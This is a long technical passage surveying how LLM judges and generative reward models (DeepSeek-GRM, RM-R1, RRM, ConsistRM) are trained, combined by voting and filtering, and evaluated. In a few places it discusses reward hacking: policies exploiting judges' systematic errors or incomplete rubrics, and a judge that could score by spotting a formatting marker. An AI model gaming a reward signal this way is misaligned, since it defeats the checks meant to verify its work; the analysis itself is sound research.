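In the first stage of training, the judge learns to imitate good judgments. DeepSeek-V2.5, a larger model, judged each training case three times. Liu and colleagues discarded judgments with wrong verdicts, and dropped a case if all three verdicts were right, because it was too easy. The model rarely reached the right verdict on some cases, so they also told it which answer was best and kept the judgment if its scores agreed. With this hint, the model sometimes cut its critique short, especially on reasoning tasks. This produced 186,000 judgments, which the team mixed with about 1.07 million general instruction examples.

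The second stage uses GRPO on 237,000 cases, with a simple rule:

reward = +1 if the labelled best answer scores higher than every other answer, and −1 otherwise.

A tie therefore counts as a failure. For a single answer, the judge must score it 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. With two answers, scores of 9 and 8 earn the same reward as 10 and 2, so the rule doesn't train the judge to make the gap reflect its confidence, even though the gap matters later, when the scores are added.

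Giving −1 instead of 0 for a failure makes no difference to GRPO, for the same reason that J1's penalty had little effect. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a similar cancellation in their training code. They had added a bonus for correct verdicts when the majority was right in both answer orders. The bonus doubled every correct reward in a group, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation then removed it, so their judge in effect trained without any reward for order consistency.

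DeepSeek-GRM samples only four judgments per group. If it is right 80% of the time on some pair, all four are right in 41% of groups, and those groups provide no training signal. The team removed cases that a smaller model judged correctly three times out of three, which should make such groups rarer. The team didn't reward correct formatting and relied instead on a strong penalty for drifting from the reference model. With a weaker penalty, the judge tended to collapse on some kinds of question.

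Reinforcement learning raised average accuracy from 68.8 to 69.9% when the judge gave one judgment with no randomness. With one random sample, accuracy rose only from 67.8 to 67.9%. But with eight samples added up, the judge scored 70.6% with reinforcement learning and 69.3% without it. Perhaps training made the errors vary more between samples, so that they cancelled better, but the paper doesn't measure this.

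### Adding up the scores

To use more computation, the judge produces k judgments, each with its own principles, and the final score of answer i is the sum

S(i) = S(i,1) + S(i,2) + … + S(i,k).

The paper calls this voting, although the method adds scores instead of counting verdicts. In one example, two programs are meant to compute a number sequence, and only the second is correct. The first judgment reported the same error in both programs and scored each 8. The other two judgments reported the error only in the faulty program, and scored the programs 5 and 9, then 7 and 10. The correct program won 27 to 20. As with J1, combining many scores also makes ties less common.

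A meta reward model can filter the judgments by grading each one, so that only the scores from the better half are added together. In the example, it graded the mistaken judgment −15.8 and the other two 1.3 and 1.7.

The table gives the 27B judge's accuracy in per cent. RMB is a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, and some of its questions have more than two answers.

| Judgments used | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RewardBench | RMB | Average |
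|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1, no randomness | 64.7 | 59.8 | 86.0 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| 1 random sample | 62.4 | 59.5 | 85.2 | 64.4 | 67.9 |
| 8 added | 64.9 | 60.3 | 87.7 | 69.5 | 70.6 |
| 32 added | 65.3 | 60.4 | 88.5 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| Best 4 of 8 added | 66.4 | 63.0 | 89.8 | 68.8 | 72.0 |
| Best 16 of 32 added | 67.2 | 63.2 | 90.4 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

Liu and colleagues report that 32 samples gain 3.1 points over one random sample, or 4.9 with the filter. But a developer who wanted only one judgment would turn off the randomness and get 69.9%. Compared with that, 32 samples add 1.1 points and the filter adds another 1.8. Much of the gain from plain voting therefore just makes up for what random sampling loses, most clearly on RMB.

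The same distinction matters when comparing J1 with DeepSeek-GRM on PPE as a whole. Whitehouse and colleagues list DeepSeek-GRM at 62.2% for one judgment, generated without randomness, and 65.2% for 32 filtered judgments. Combining 32 judgments without the filter gives about 62.9%, so the filter accounts for most of the three-point gain. On the same benchmark, 32 samples raised the 70B J1 judge's score by 0.8 points.

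If repeated sampling helps because the principles vary, a developer should vary them as much as possible. *CE-RM* (2026) tested this with a 4B judge that writes its criteria first and then evaluates the answer. At a similar total budget, four sets of criteria with two evaluations each worked best. Choosing good criteria apparently mattered more than applying one set repeatedly.

### More samples or a larger model

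The DeepSeek team also trained a judge from its 671-billion-parameter model. That judge scored 88.4% on RewardBench with one judgment. The 27B judge reached 88.5% with 32 sampled judgments, and 89.8% with the best four of eight. Liu and colleagues conclude that taking more samples can help more than using a larger model.

The comparison is uneven because the team lacked the resources to give the larger judge the same training. The larger judge had no reinforcement learning and was trained on only 50,000 filtered judgments. Without reinforcement learning, the 27B judge scored 84.5% with one judgment and 85.3% with eight, well below the larger model. Drawing 32 samples from the 27B judge doesn't save computation either. Multiplying 27 billion parameters by 32 gives 864 billion, which is more than the larger model has, and the larger model uses only some of its parameters for each token. The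 smaller judge does need less memory, and it can produce its samples in parallel, so extra samples add little waiting time.

### When a majority vote helps

Suppose a judge is right with probability p each time it votes, and its votes are independent. The probability that a majority of k votes is right, for odd k, is the sum of

C(k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k − j)

over every j from (k + 1)/2 to k, where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose which j votes are right. With p = 0.6 and five votes, the chances of three, four and five correct votes are 34.6%, 25.9% and 7.8%. They add up to 68.3%, so five votes beat one by more than eight points, and further votes would bring the accuracy as close to 100% as the developer wished.

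This assumes that p is 0.6 on every item. A judge can also average 60% by being right 80% of the time on half the items and 40% on the other half.

| Votes | Items with p = 0.8 | Items with p = 0.4 | All items |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 80.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 35.2% | 62.4% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 31.7% | 63.0% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 26.7% | 62.3% |
| 31 | 100.0% | 12.8% | 56.4% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 50% |

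Voting picks the judge's more frequent verdict on each item, so it removes occasional mistakes on the easier half and occasional correct verdicts on the harder half. With unlimited votes, the judge is perfectly consistent but right only half the time, which is less accurate than a single vote. ConsistRM, which trains on majority votes, has the same problem.

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, worked out when such a curve turns down. Two extra votes can change the outcome only if the count stands one vote apart and both new votes go against the leader. If the count stands at m to m − 1, the change in an item's accuracy is proportional to

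(p(1 − p))^m × (2p − 1).

When the number of votes rises from three to five (m = 2), the easier half gains 0.0154 and the harder half loses 0.0115. From five to seven, the gain is 0.0025 and the loss is 0.0028, so overall accuracy peaks at five. At that point the majority is already right on nearly all the easier items, but it can still become less accurate on the harder ones.

A judge with 60% accuracy on a benchmark could fit either case, and a developer can find out which only by repeating the judgments on items with known answers. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* for judges that decide whether a long piece of AI work meets a stated requirement. On coding tasks, three votes raised GPT-OSS-120B's score by 0.6 points over one vote, but nine votes lowered it by 3.6. This judge was wrong in most of its nine runs on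 about a fifth of the requirements, and a single vote on those requirements was right only 10.5% of the time. The other five judges gained 0.6 to 4.0 points from nine votes.

Adding more votes can fail to help on harder material. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), a judge of mathematical proofs had to catch as many wrong proofs as possible while rejecting at most 5% of the correct ones. Going from 16 to 64 votes changed its catch rate from 41.4% to 39.7% on one set and left it at 35.6% on another. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), which tested models on answering questions rather than judging answers, majority voting made results worse on 56.6% of 198 graduate-level science problems for one small model and on 65.7% for another.

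DeepSeek-GRM sums the scores from its judgments, so a judgment with a wider gap between the answers counts for more. If six judgments favour answer A by one point and four favour answer B by three, A wins a majority vote but B wins the sum by six points. With unlimited samples, the sum picks the answer with the higher average score, which may differ from the one most judgments favour. This weighting helps if the judge gives wider gaps when it is right, but its training reward did not encourage that.

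Reasoning can make a model's errors less varied. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to a question were more likely to be the same with reasoning on. A judge choosing between two answers can be wrong in only one way, so its wrong verdicts already match and reasoning can't make them more alike.

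Using different judges helps only partly. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. The ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, by the usual formula for correlated measurements, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21). At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide less information than five independent ones.

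### A filter with errors of its own

The meta reward model is a scalar model that also started from Gemma-2-27B. It reads the query, the answers and one judgment, and outputs a number indicating whether the judgment is right. The team trained it on earlier judgments by DeepSeek-V2.5 and DeepSeek-GRM, marking each judgment right or wrong by comparing its scores with the labels.

Such a filter can overcome the limit on voting because it can change which verdict has the majority. Suppose the judge is right 40% of the time on some pair, and the filter keeps 80% of the right judgments and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 judgments, 32 right and 24 wrong ones remain, so the right verdict wins. If the judge is right only 20% of the time, the same filter leaves 16 right and 32 wrong judgments, so the wrong verdict still wins. A filter that favors wrong judgments can also overturn a correct majority.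 If the judge is right 80% of the time, but the filter keeps only 20% of the right judgments and 90% of the wrong ones, the wrong verdict wins 18 to 16.

DeepSeek's rule of keeping half the judgments also limits how much filtering can help. If fewer than a quarter of the judgments are right, most of those kept will be wrong, even with a perfect filter. The summed scores might still favor the correct answer if a right judgment has a wide gap between its scores. Keeping fewer judgments avoids this problem but relies more heavily on the filter. Liu and colleagues tried keeping several different numbers of judgments out of 32.

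| Judgments kept | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RewardBench | RMB | Average |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 32 (no filter) | 65.3 | 60.4 | 88.5 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| 16 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 90.4 | 70.3 | 72.8 |
| 8 | 67.2 | 64.7 | 89.7 | 69.1 | 72.7 |
| 1 | 67.1 | 65.2 | 88.5 | 65.2 | 71.5 |

On PPE Correctness, accuracy rises as the filter keeps fewer judgments. On RMB, keeping only the top-rated judgment lowers accuracy by 4.5 points compared with using no filter. The scalar reward model that the team trained on the same preference data is similarly strong on PPE Correctness (66.7%) and weak on RMB (57.9%). The filter may therefore be partly scoring the answers itself, as a scalar reward model would, and favouring judgments that agree with its scores. Hiding the critiques from the filter would test this, but the paper reports no such experiment.

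The gain on PPE Correctness is also uneven. About two thirds of the 2.8 points gained by keeping 16 judgments come from instruction following, where accuracy rose from 61.0% to 70.4%. Accuracy on code rose only from 49.9% to 50.8%, which is still about chance, while the scalar reward model reached 68.8%.

These are net figures. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) separates rescues, where a method replaces a wrong majority answer with a right one, from regressions, where it replaces a right one with a wrong one. A net gain of three points could mean three rescues per hundred cases and no regressions, or thirteen rescues and ten regressions. The DeepSeek paper doesn't give the two counts, so it's unclear how many correct majorities its filter overturned.

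The filter's only outside information comes from labels, which can be wrong. The paper describes a user who complained that an assistant's cryptocurrency prices were out of date. One answer admitted to having no live data and explained where to find prices, while the other gave a new list of supposedly real-time prices. DeepSeek-GRM gave the first answer a 7 and the second a 5, but the second is labeled as better. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure of the judge, which had no means of checking the prices. But the model that wrote the list may well have had no live data either, in which case the judge's verdict was better than the label. A filter trained on such labels would learn to discard judgments that favor honest answers.

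It is also uncertain how well a learned filter works on unfamiliar questions. Althoubi trained a combination of six signals to choose among a model's answers, and it gave no improvement outside its training domain. DeepSeek's filter takes the whole critique as input, so it has more information to use, and it helped on average across four benchmarks.

A correct reference answer helps much more than voting or filtering. Showing DeepSeek-GRM the correct answer raised its accuracy on PPE Correctness from 59.8% to 91.6% with a single judgment. Most of its errors there evidently came from not knowing the right answer. Open-ended questions have no such reference answer.

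### No policy trained against the judge

Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-GRM only on fixed sets of answers. They leave training a policy against it to future work and name the judge's slowness as an obstacle.

Voting might help less in policy training than on these benchmarks. Random errors in the reward largely cancel over thousands of updates, even if the judge scores each answer only once. But systematic errors push the policy in the same direction every time, and voting makes them more consistent. Summing 32 judgments could therefore make learning steadier without protecting against reward hacking. The filter offers some protection if it rejects judgments that contain these systematic errors, but training would then favor answers that mislead both the judge and the filter.

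Raychev and colleagues trained policies against reasoning judges on creative writing. Voting over five or 16 judgments made their judges only modestly more accurate, so they saved computation by using one judgment for each order of the two answers. On fixed pairs of stories, their reasoning judges were more accurate than judges that gave only a verdict, but the verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so reasoning itself may not explain why the policies differed. The gold judge that ranked the policies was also a verdict-only model and may have favoured policies trained against judges of its own kind. A smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

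## RM-R1 and Reward Reasoning Models: longer reasoning before the verdict

DeepSeek-GRM uses its extra computation to judge the same answers many times. Two families of judges from May 2025, RM-R1 and the Reward Reasoning Model (RRM), use more of it to write longer judgments. The extra length can add new evidence about which answer is right, as when a judge solves a mathematics problem itself and compares its result with the two answers. But a judge can also form a first impression and write several hundred words defending it, which makes the verdict no more reliable. Both judges receive the same training reward if their verdicts match the label.

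### Solving the problem or writing a rubric

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) describes a pairwise judge that first sorts the user's question into one of two types. "Reasoning" covers mathematics, code and anything that needs specialist knowledge or several steps of inference. For these questions, the judge writes its own solution and then compares both answers with it. "Chat" covers open-ended conversation, rewriting, safety and simple factual questions. For these, the judge writes a rubric (a list of weighted criteria), explains why it chose those criteria, and compares the answers on each one.

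The sorting therefore determines whether the judge produces its own evidence. If a factual question is classified as chat, the prompt doesn't ask the judge to answer it before comparing the two answers.

Only half of the RM-R1 models use this procedure. They start from Qwen-2.5 chat models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The other half start from Qwen models of the same sizes that DeepSeek had already trained on 800,000 examples to reason at length. The prompt printed in the paper for these models contains instructions to compare impartially and give a verdict, but nothing about question types or rubrics.

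### Borrowed rationales, then a reward

Chen and colleagues trained the chat-based versions in two stages. The first was distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's output. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged about 8,700 pairs and got about a quarter of them wrong, mostly harder chat questions. The team gave those cases to OpenAI's o3, along with the faulty rationale and the correct verdict, and o3 wrote a new rationale leading to that verdict. Roughly 2,200 of the training rationales were therefore written to support a verdict supplied in advance. They may be good arguments, but a judge that imitates them could learn to justify a verdict without learning to find the right one.

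The second stage was GRPO on about 64,000 pairs, with seven judgments per pair and a simple rule:

reward = +1 if the verdict matches the label, and −1 otherwise.

As with J1, a bonus for correct formatting made no significant difference.

Chen and colleagues removed about 30% of Skywork, their main source of preference pairs, because the rejected answers in that portion consistently contained a formatting marker that the accepted answers lacked. A judge could have earned full reward on those pairs by looking for the marker, regardless of what it wrote about the mathematics.

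Several versions of the 32B judge were trained and tested on RewardBench to measure what each part of the method contributes. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

| 32B judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen before training | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, plain prompt | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
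| The same, with a rubric for every question | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| The same, with questions sorted into two types | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| Distillation first (RM-R1) | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

Reinforcement learning with a plain prompt accounts for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained. The paper concludes that distillation helps in every category, but accuracy on reasoning questions fell by 1.1 points. The largest gain was in easy chat, where distillation recovered most of what reinforcement learning had lost.

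Distillation did make training steadier. Without it, the 14B judge wrote longer and longer rationales until its reward dropped sharply near the end. With it, the rationales first got shorter and then longer again, while the reward rose throughout.

### Training without supplied rationales

*Reward Reasoning Model* (Guo, Chi and colleagues, 2025) skips the distillation stage, so its judge, RRM, is not shown examples of good judging. The team, from Microsoft Research, Tsinghua University and Peking University, started from Qwen models that DeepSeek had already trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's output, the same models used for half of the RM-R1 family. RRM receives two answers, reasons about them and must choose one, because the prompt forbids ties. The reward is again +1 or −1, and GRPO compares 16 judgments of each pair.

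The team assembled about 420,000 pairs. Some came from existing preference collections, and GPT-4o labelled another 80,000. For the remaining 180,000, small models responded to questions with known answers, and a program found one correct and one incorrect response to each question. The 32B judge trained on a mixture of all these sources, and the 7B judge trained on a mixture without the 180,000 checked pairs.

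Guo and colleagues also trained a control, DirectJudge, on the same data and base models, but made it give its verdict without reasoning. Comparing the reasoning models with this control is the most useful comparison in either paper. The figures are again RewardBench accuracies in per cent.

| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DirectJudge-7B | 86.0 | 69.7 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.2 |
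| RRM-7B | 87.7 | 70.4 | 80.7 | 90.0 | 82.2 |
| DirectJudge-32B | 96.1 | 85.1 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 90.4 |
| RRM-32B | 94.7 | 81.1 | 90.7 | 98.3 | 91.2 |

Reasoning cut the 32B judge's error rate on mathematics, code and logic from 9.1% to 1.7%, but it lowered average accuracy across the other three categories by 0.8 points at 7B and 1.4 points at 32B. RRM-32B was wrong on 18.9% of the hard chat pairs, compared with 14.9% for DirectJudge-32B.

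### What the added reasoning does

One would expect this if reasoning helps mainly by letting the judge solve the problem. RM-R1's ablation is also consistent with that explanation. Sorting the questions by type and telling the judge to solve the reasoning ones itself raised accuracy on them from 94.2% to 96.3%, but barely changed accuracy on hard chat. The effect is smaller than in RRM, perhaps because a judge with a plain prompt often solves problems without being told to, as J1 did.

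The choice of base model gives a third piece of evidence. On RM-Bench's mathematics questions, the 7B version of RM-R1 that started from a reasoning model scored 83.9%, and the 32B version that started from a chat model scored 80.2%. On RMB's questions about helpfulness and harmlessness, the 7B judge scored 55.1% and the 32B judge 73.0%. Skill at mathematics evidently helps a judge recognise correct mathematics but does little to help it judge whether a response is helpful or harmless.

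In the RM-R1 paper, Chen and colleagues trained two 32B judges by imitation on the same 9,000 or so pairs, one to give only a verdict and the other to write a rationale as well. The rationales added 0.2 points on RewardBench and 1.5 on RM-Bench, but 5.1 on RMB, where most questions have no solution to work out. So a written comparison can help with open-ended questions too. It may help because the judge considers more criteria before deciding. But the rationales came from Claude and o3, so the judge may instead have learned the standards of two stronger models. Forcing the trained judge to give its verdict immediately would help separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

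Individual rationales are harder to interpret than these averages. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a user asked for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Answer A listed eleven symptoms without explanation, while answer B explained seven. A 14B judge trained without distillation gave relevance the most weight and picked A. RM-R1 gave accuracy the most weight, generated the objection that painful skin lesions and vision loss are not typical of the disease, and picked B, which matched the label.

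The paper presents this as a judgment of the answers' content, but sickle-cell disease can damage the retina, and medical guides list vision problems among its symptoms. RM-R1 also gave Answer A no credit for naming jaundice and swollen hands and feet, two well-known signs that B omits. The judge had classified the question as chat, so it never wrote its own list of symptoms, which might have exposed the mistake. This rationale would have earned the full reward during training.

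RRM's published rationales are similarly mixed. In one, the judge compares two programs for a problem about powers of three and tries the code on some examples, which can produce new evidence. In another, it has to determine whether a user meant exponentiation or multiplication. It first judges exponentiation more probable, then reverses both that judgment and its preference a few lines later. The excerpt contains no new fact that explains the change, though it omits parts of the rationale.

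Guo and colleagues also counted words that suggest particular habits of reasoning. RRM-32B used phrases such as "wait" and "make sure" in 63% of its judgments, compared with 53% for its base model. It used words of comparison in 90%, compared with 85% for the base model, but these include "more", which is hard to avoid when comparing two answers. Neither the counts nor verdict accuracy can show whether a check found an error or merely interrupted the argument. A later experiment measured directly how often judges of this kind reach the right verdict for unsound reasons.

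### Choosing which rationales to learn from

If several rationales lead to the right verdict, a developer can try to train on the best one. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonGRM*, rank them with a score:

R* = mean probability of the rationale's tokens × mean probability of the verdict's tokens.

The probabilities come from the model that wrote the rationale, so the score favours text that the model is likely to generate and verdicts to which it assigns high probability. The paper calls the first factor self-consistency. This factor doesn't check the rationale against evidence, so a fluent mistake can score well.

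The gains from this selection were small. Training three chat models on randomly chosen rationales with correct verdicts raised their RewardBench accuracy by 4.3 to 10.6 points. Choosing the rationales by R* added another 0.3 to 0.8 points.

An example from the same paper suggests that judges sometimes find the relevant evidence but fail to weigh it properly. A user asked how long it takes to become a certified accountant. One answer put the education at two to three years, then mentioned a requirement equal to about five years of study. ReasonGRM's base model identified the contradiction, but its reasoning went back and forth and it still chose that answer because it was more detailed. ReasonGRM identified the same contradiction and chose the other answer. RRM's word counts would have classed the base model's back-and-forth as reflection.

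*Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training a judge to write rationales. Both begin with 707 judgments written by DeepSeek-R1. In one method, a second model is given the opposite of the judge's verdict and writes an argument for it. The judge learns to imitate that argument if it supports the correct verdict and to avoid it otherwise. The other method is GRPO with a rule-based reward, mainly for the correct verdict.

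GRPO raised an 8B Llama judge's RewardBench score from 68.8% to 84.1% and a 7B Qwen judge's from 77.4% to 85.3%. The method that uses reasons written to support a given verdict scored only slightly lower, at 83.2% and 83.3%, so such reasons can produce most of the gain. It is therefore risky to infer from a higher score that a judge has learned to work out its verdicts from evidence.

### Longer judgments or more of them

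Chen and colleagues trained a 14B version of RM-R1 five times, with output limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens, and tested each judge at its own limit. Accuracy rose with the limit. But since the same limit applied during training, the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from longer reasoning during judging.

The RRM team instead cut off trained judges' reasoning at different points, leaving 100 tokens for the verdict. Accuracy rose with the permitted length for judges with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. This is a cleaner test, but it mainly shows that interrupting a judge's reasoning makes it less accurate. A judge that has finished reasoning may gain nothing from continuing, and Huang and colleagues found that longer thinking didn't necessarily make their judge more accurate.

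RRM varies the length of its reasoning when the token limit allows. In slides for the NeurIPS conference, Guo and colleagues report that it used an average of 848 thinking tokens on RewardBench's reasoning questions, 422 on chat, 364 on hard chat and 320 on safety. They conclude that the judge adapts its effort to task complexity, but it used fewer tokens on hard chat than on ordinary chat despite making far more mistakes on hard chat. The length seems to depend more on the type of question than on how likely the judge is to get it wrong.

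Neither paper compares one long judgment with several short ones at the same total number of tokens, but the RewardBench results allow a rough comparison. On reasoning questions, thinking before the verdict raised the 32B judge's score by 7.4 points, and a majority vote over 16 judgments added another 0.3. The 7B judge gained 10.5 points from thinking and 3.8 from voting, so extra samples helped more where the judge still made many mistakes.

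On hard chat, voting over 16 samples raised RRM-32B's accuracy only from 81.1% to 81.4%, so most of its errors must recur from sample to sample. DirectJudge-32B reached 85.1% with a single verdict and no reasoning.

On three knowledge and mathematics subjects from PPE, RRM-32B was right on 80.7% of pairs with a single judgment per pair. With 32 judgments combined per pair, the 70B J1 judge reached 78.2% and DeepSeek-GRM with its filter reached 65.0%. The judges started from different base models, so the differences can't be attributed entirely to reasoning length. The RRM figures also come from a single random order of each pair, so they don't measure how often reversing the order would change the verdict.

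Larger models also scored higher. From 7 to 32 billion parameters, the average score over three benchmarks rose from 73.9 to 81.2% for the RM-R1 version built on chat models and from 69.2 to 81.5% for the version built on reasoning models. Chen and colleagues report that larger models also gained more from training, and they fit a straight line to that trend. They had only three sizes to fit, so their extrapolation to 72 billion parameters is speculative.

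### Tournaments for more than two answers

RRM can compare only two answers at a time, but a developer may need to choose among eight or 32. Guo and colleagues offer two procedures. One is a knockout tournament, in which answers are paired at random and each winner advances. Every match eliminates one answer, so n answers need only n − 1 matches, but a single wrong verdict can eliminate the best answer. If only one of eight answers is correct and the judge is right 90% of the time in each match, the correct answer survives all three rounds with a probability of 0.9³, or about 73%.

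In a round robin, every answer meets every other, which takes n(n − 1)/2 matches. The results then determine an Elo rating for each answer, as in chess. Elo uses the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400)).

A lead of 400 points corresponds to an expected score of about 91%. An answer gains points when it does better than its rating predicts and loses them when it does worse, so one wrong verdict doesn't eliminate it.

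The team tested both procedures on MATH, a set of competition problems, with eight answers to each problem. The table shows the percentage of problems on which the chosen answer was correct and the number of judgments each method needs if the round robin compares each pair once.

| Method | Judgments per problem | RRM-7B | RRM-32B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Knockout | 7 | 88.2 | 90.0 |
| Round robin | 28 | 88.5 | 90.3 |
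| Knockout, eight votes per match | 56 | 88.7 | 90.4 |
| Round robin, eight votes per match | 224 | 88.8 | 90.5 |

Taking the most common final answer, without any judge, gave 86.8%, and a perfect judge would have reached 91.7%. With the 32B judge, a simple knockout of seven judgments closed about two thirds of the gap between them. Using 32 times as many judgments added only half a point. A larger judge helped more than extra judgments, since a simple knockout with RRM-32B beat every method with RRM-7B.

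Comparing 32 answers takes 31 matches in a knockout and 496 in a round robin. On the three PPE subjects, a knockout with RRM-32B found a correct answer 77.4% of the time, compared with 55.8% for a scalar reward model from Skywork. Using five votes per match raised RRM-32B's score to 79.7%.

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every answer, but a knockout tournament mainly identifies the winner. Rating every answer works better but takes more computation. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) reduces the computation by comparing each new answer with three that the policy has already finished, so judging can begin before the whole group is complete. Some answers face stronger opponents than others, so counting wins would be unfair. The system instead estimates each answer's strength with the Bradley-Terry formula.

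### Training policies with RRM's verdicts

Guo and colleagues used RRM as a reward to train a 7B reasoning model on general questions without reference answers. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and RRM-32B compared each one with four others chosen at random. GRPO used the resulting Elo ratings as rewards. Random pairing saved no comparisons at this group size, since it took 32 per question and comparing every pair once would have taken 28.

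The accuracy of the policy trained with RRM rose steadily on two tests with known answers: MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Guo and colleagues report in their slides that RRM produced higher and more stable gains than a Skywork scalar reward model. RRM does not score either test, so the gains are good evidence that its verdicts carried information about correctness. However, this evidence covers one policy over a limited run, and in a later experiment a policy trained on RRM-32B collapsed.

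The judging takes a lot of computation. RRM averages 848 tokens per judgment on reasoning questions, so 32 matches take about 27,000 tokens, while a scalar model would compute eight numbers. Chen and colleagues suggest letting the policy write its next batch of answers while the judge works on the current one, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

In a second experiment, RRM only labelled data. Three judges each picked the better answer in pairs of answers to 80,000 prompts, and the team trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on each judge's choices using direct preference optimisation. The model's Arena-Hard score rose from 18.3 to 51.9 with GPT-4o's labels, 53.8 with RRM-7B's and 55.4 with RRM-32B's. The confidence intervals overlap, so the ranking of the three judges is uncertain. Arena-Hard's judge may also share some of RRM's preferences. Direct preference optimisation learns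 from a fixed set of pairs, so the experiment is a weak test of overoptimisation.

Chen and colleagues trained no policy with RM-R1. Its rubrics could create a weakness, since a policy gets no reward for qualities the rubric leaves out. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that policies may exploit incomplete rubrics, so a higher rubric score need not mean a better answer. Neither the RM-R1 team nor the Reward Reasoning Models team compared policies trained with judges that reasoned at different lengths, as Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale later did.

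## ConsistRM: agreement in place of labels

J1, DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1 and RRM were all trained on answers with known labels. Labels are expensive to collect, and people may be unable to supply them for hard questions. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) leaves them out of the reward. It rewards the judge for matching a pseudo-label computed from the judge's own present and past verdicts. The team, from the Chinese internet company Baidu, presented the method at the language-technology conference ACL in July 2026.

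Averaged over five benchmarks, the judge did slightly better than the same model trained on human labels. This is surprising because reversing every human label in the training set would not change the judge's reward.

### From eight verdicts to a pseudo-label

The judge reads a question and two answers, writes two to four criteria, assesses each answer and names the better one. A verdict for the first answer counts as −1 and a verdict for the second as +1. Each time a pair comes up in training, the judge writes eight judgments, and the average of their verdicts is the current vote:

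vote = (v1 + v2 + … + v8) / 8.

A single vote can be unreliable early in training, so the system also keeps a list of the pseudo-labels it has already given to the pair. The first entry comes from the untrained model. The average of the list is the memory:

memory = sum of earlier pseudo-labels / number of earlier pseudo-labels.

The new pseudo-label is the sign of the two together:

pseudo-label = sign(vote + memory).

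The pseudo-label is +1 or −1, or 0 if the sum is zero. A verdict earns +1 if it matches a nonzero pseudo-label and −1 if it doesn't. When the pseudo-label is 0, the system abstains, and every judgment in the correct format earns 0. A judgment in the wrong format earns −5.

The last part of the reward compares the eight rationales with one another, using an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. The rationales that most resemble the rest earn an extra 0.1 if their verdict matches the pseudo-label. Liang and colleagues argue that a widely shared assessment is more stable and more representative. But the judge's rationales are compared only with each other, not with a reference set from people, and similar rationales can support opposite verdicts. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether a national health insurance system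 works from the top down or the bottom up. The judge made many of the same points about the two answers before and after training, but its verdict reversed.

### One wrong pair, step by step

Suppose the second answer is better, so the right verdict is +1, and three of the judge's eight verdicts are right. The vote is (3 − 5)/8 = −0.25. Suppose also that the memory holds one wrong label (−1) and two abstentions (0 each), which average about −0.33. The vote and the memory average add up to −0.58, so the pseudo-label is −1, which is wrong.

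The five wrong verdicts now receive +1 each and the three right ones −1. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.968, so GRPO gives each wrong judgment an advantage of about +0.77 and each right one about −1.29, before any bonus for the rationale. If four of the five wrong judgments also get the bonus, the advantage of those four rises only to about +0.79.

This update makes the wrong verdict more probable. If only two of the eight verdicts are right the next time training reaches this pair, the vote is −0.5. The memory, which has gained another wrong label, is also −0.5, so the sum falls from −0.58 to −1. Each right verdict now gets an advantage of −1.73, a heavier penalty than before. Once all eight verdicts are wrong, the judge is perfectly consistent on this pair, and no later vote will correct it unless training on other pairs changes its verdicts on this one.

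The memory also makes recovery harder. The table shows how many of the eight verdicts must be right for the pseudo-label to be right.

| Memory (right verdict = +1) | Right verdicts needed for a right pseudo-label | Right verdicts that lead to abstention |
|---:|---:|---:|
| −1 | impossible | 8 |
| −0.5 | 7 | 6 |
| −0.33 | 6 | none |
| 0 | 5 | 4 |
| +0.33 | 3 | none |
| +1 | 1 | 0 |

Abstention is meant to keep doubtful labels from dominating training, but it happens only when the sum is exactly zero. A four-to-three vote with one unusable output would not produce a zero, nor would a vote of −0.25 combined with a memory of +0.33. The judge in the example was almost evenly divided, which is when abstaining would be most useful, yet the system gave the judge's wrong verdicts full credit. Abstaining whenever the sum was small would catch more such cases but leave fewer pairs to learn from.

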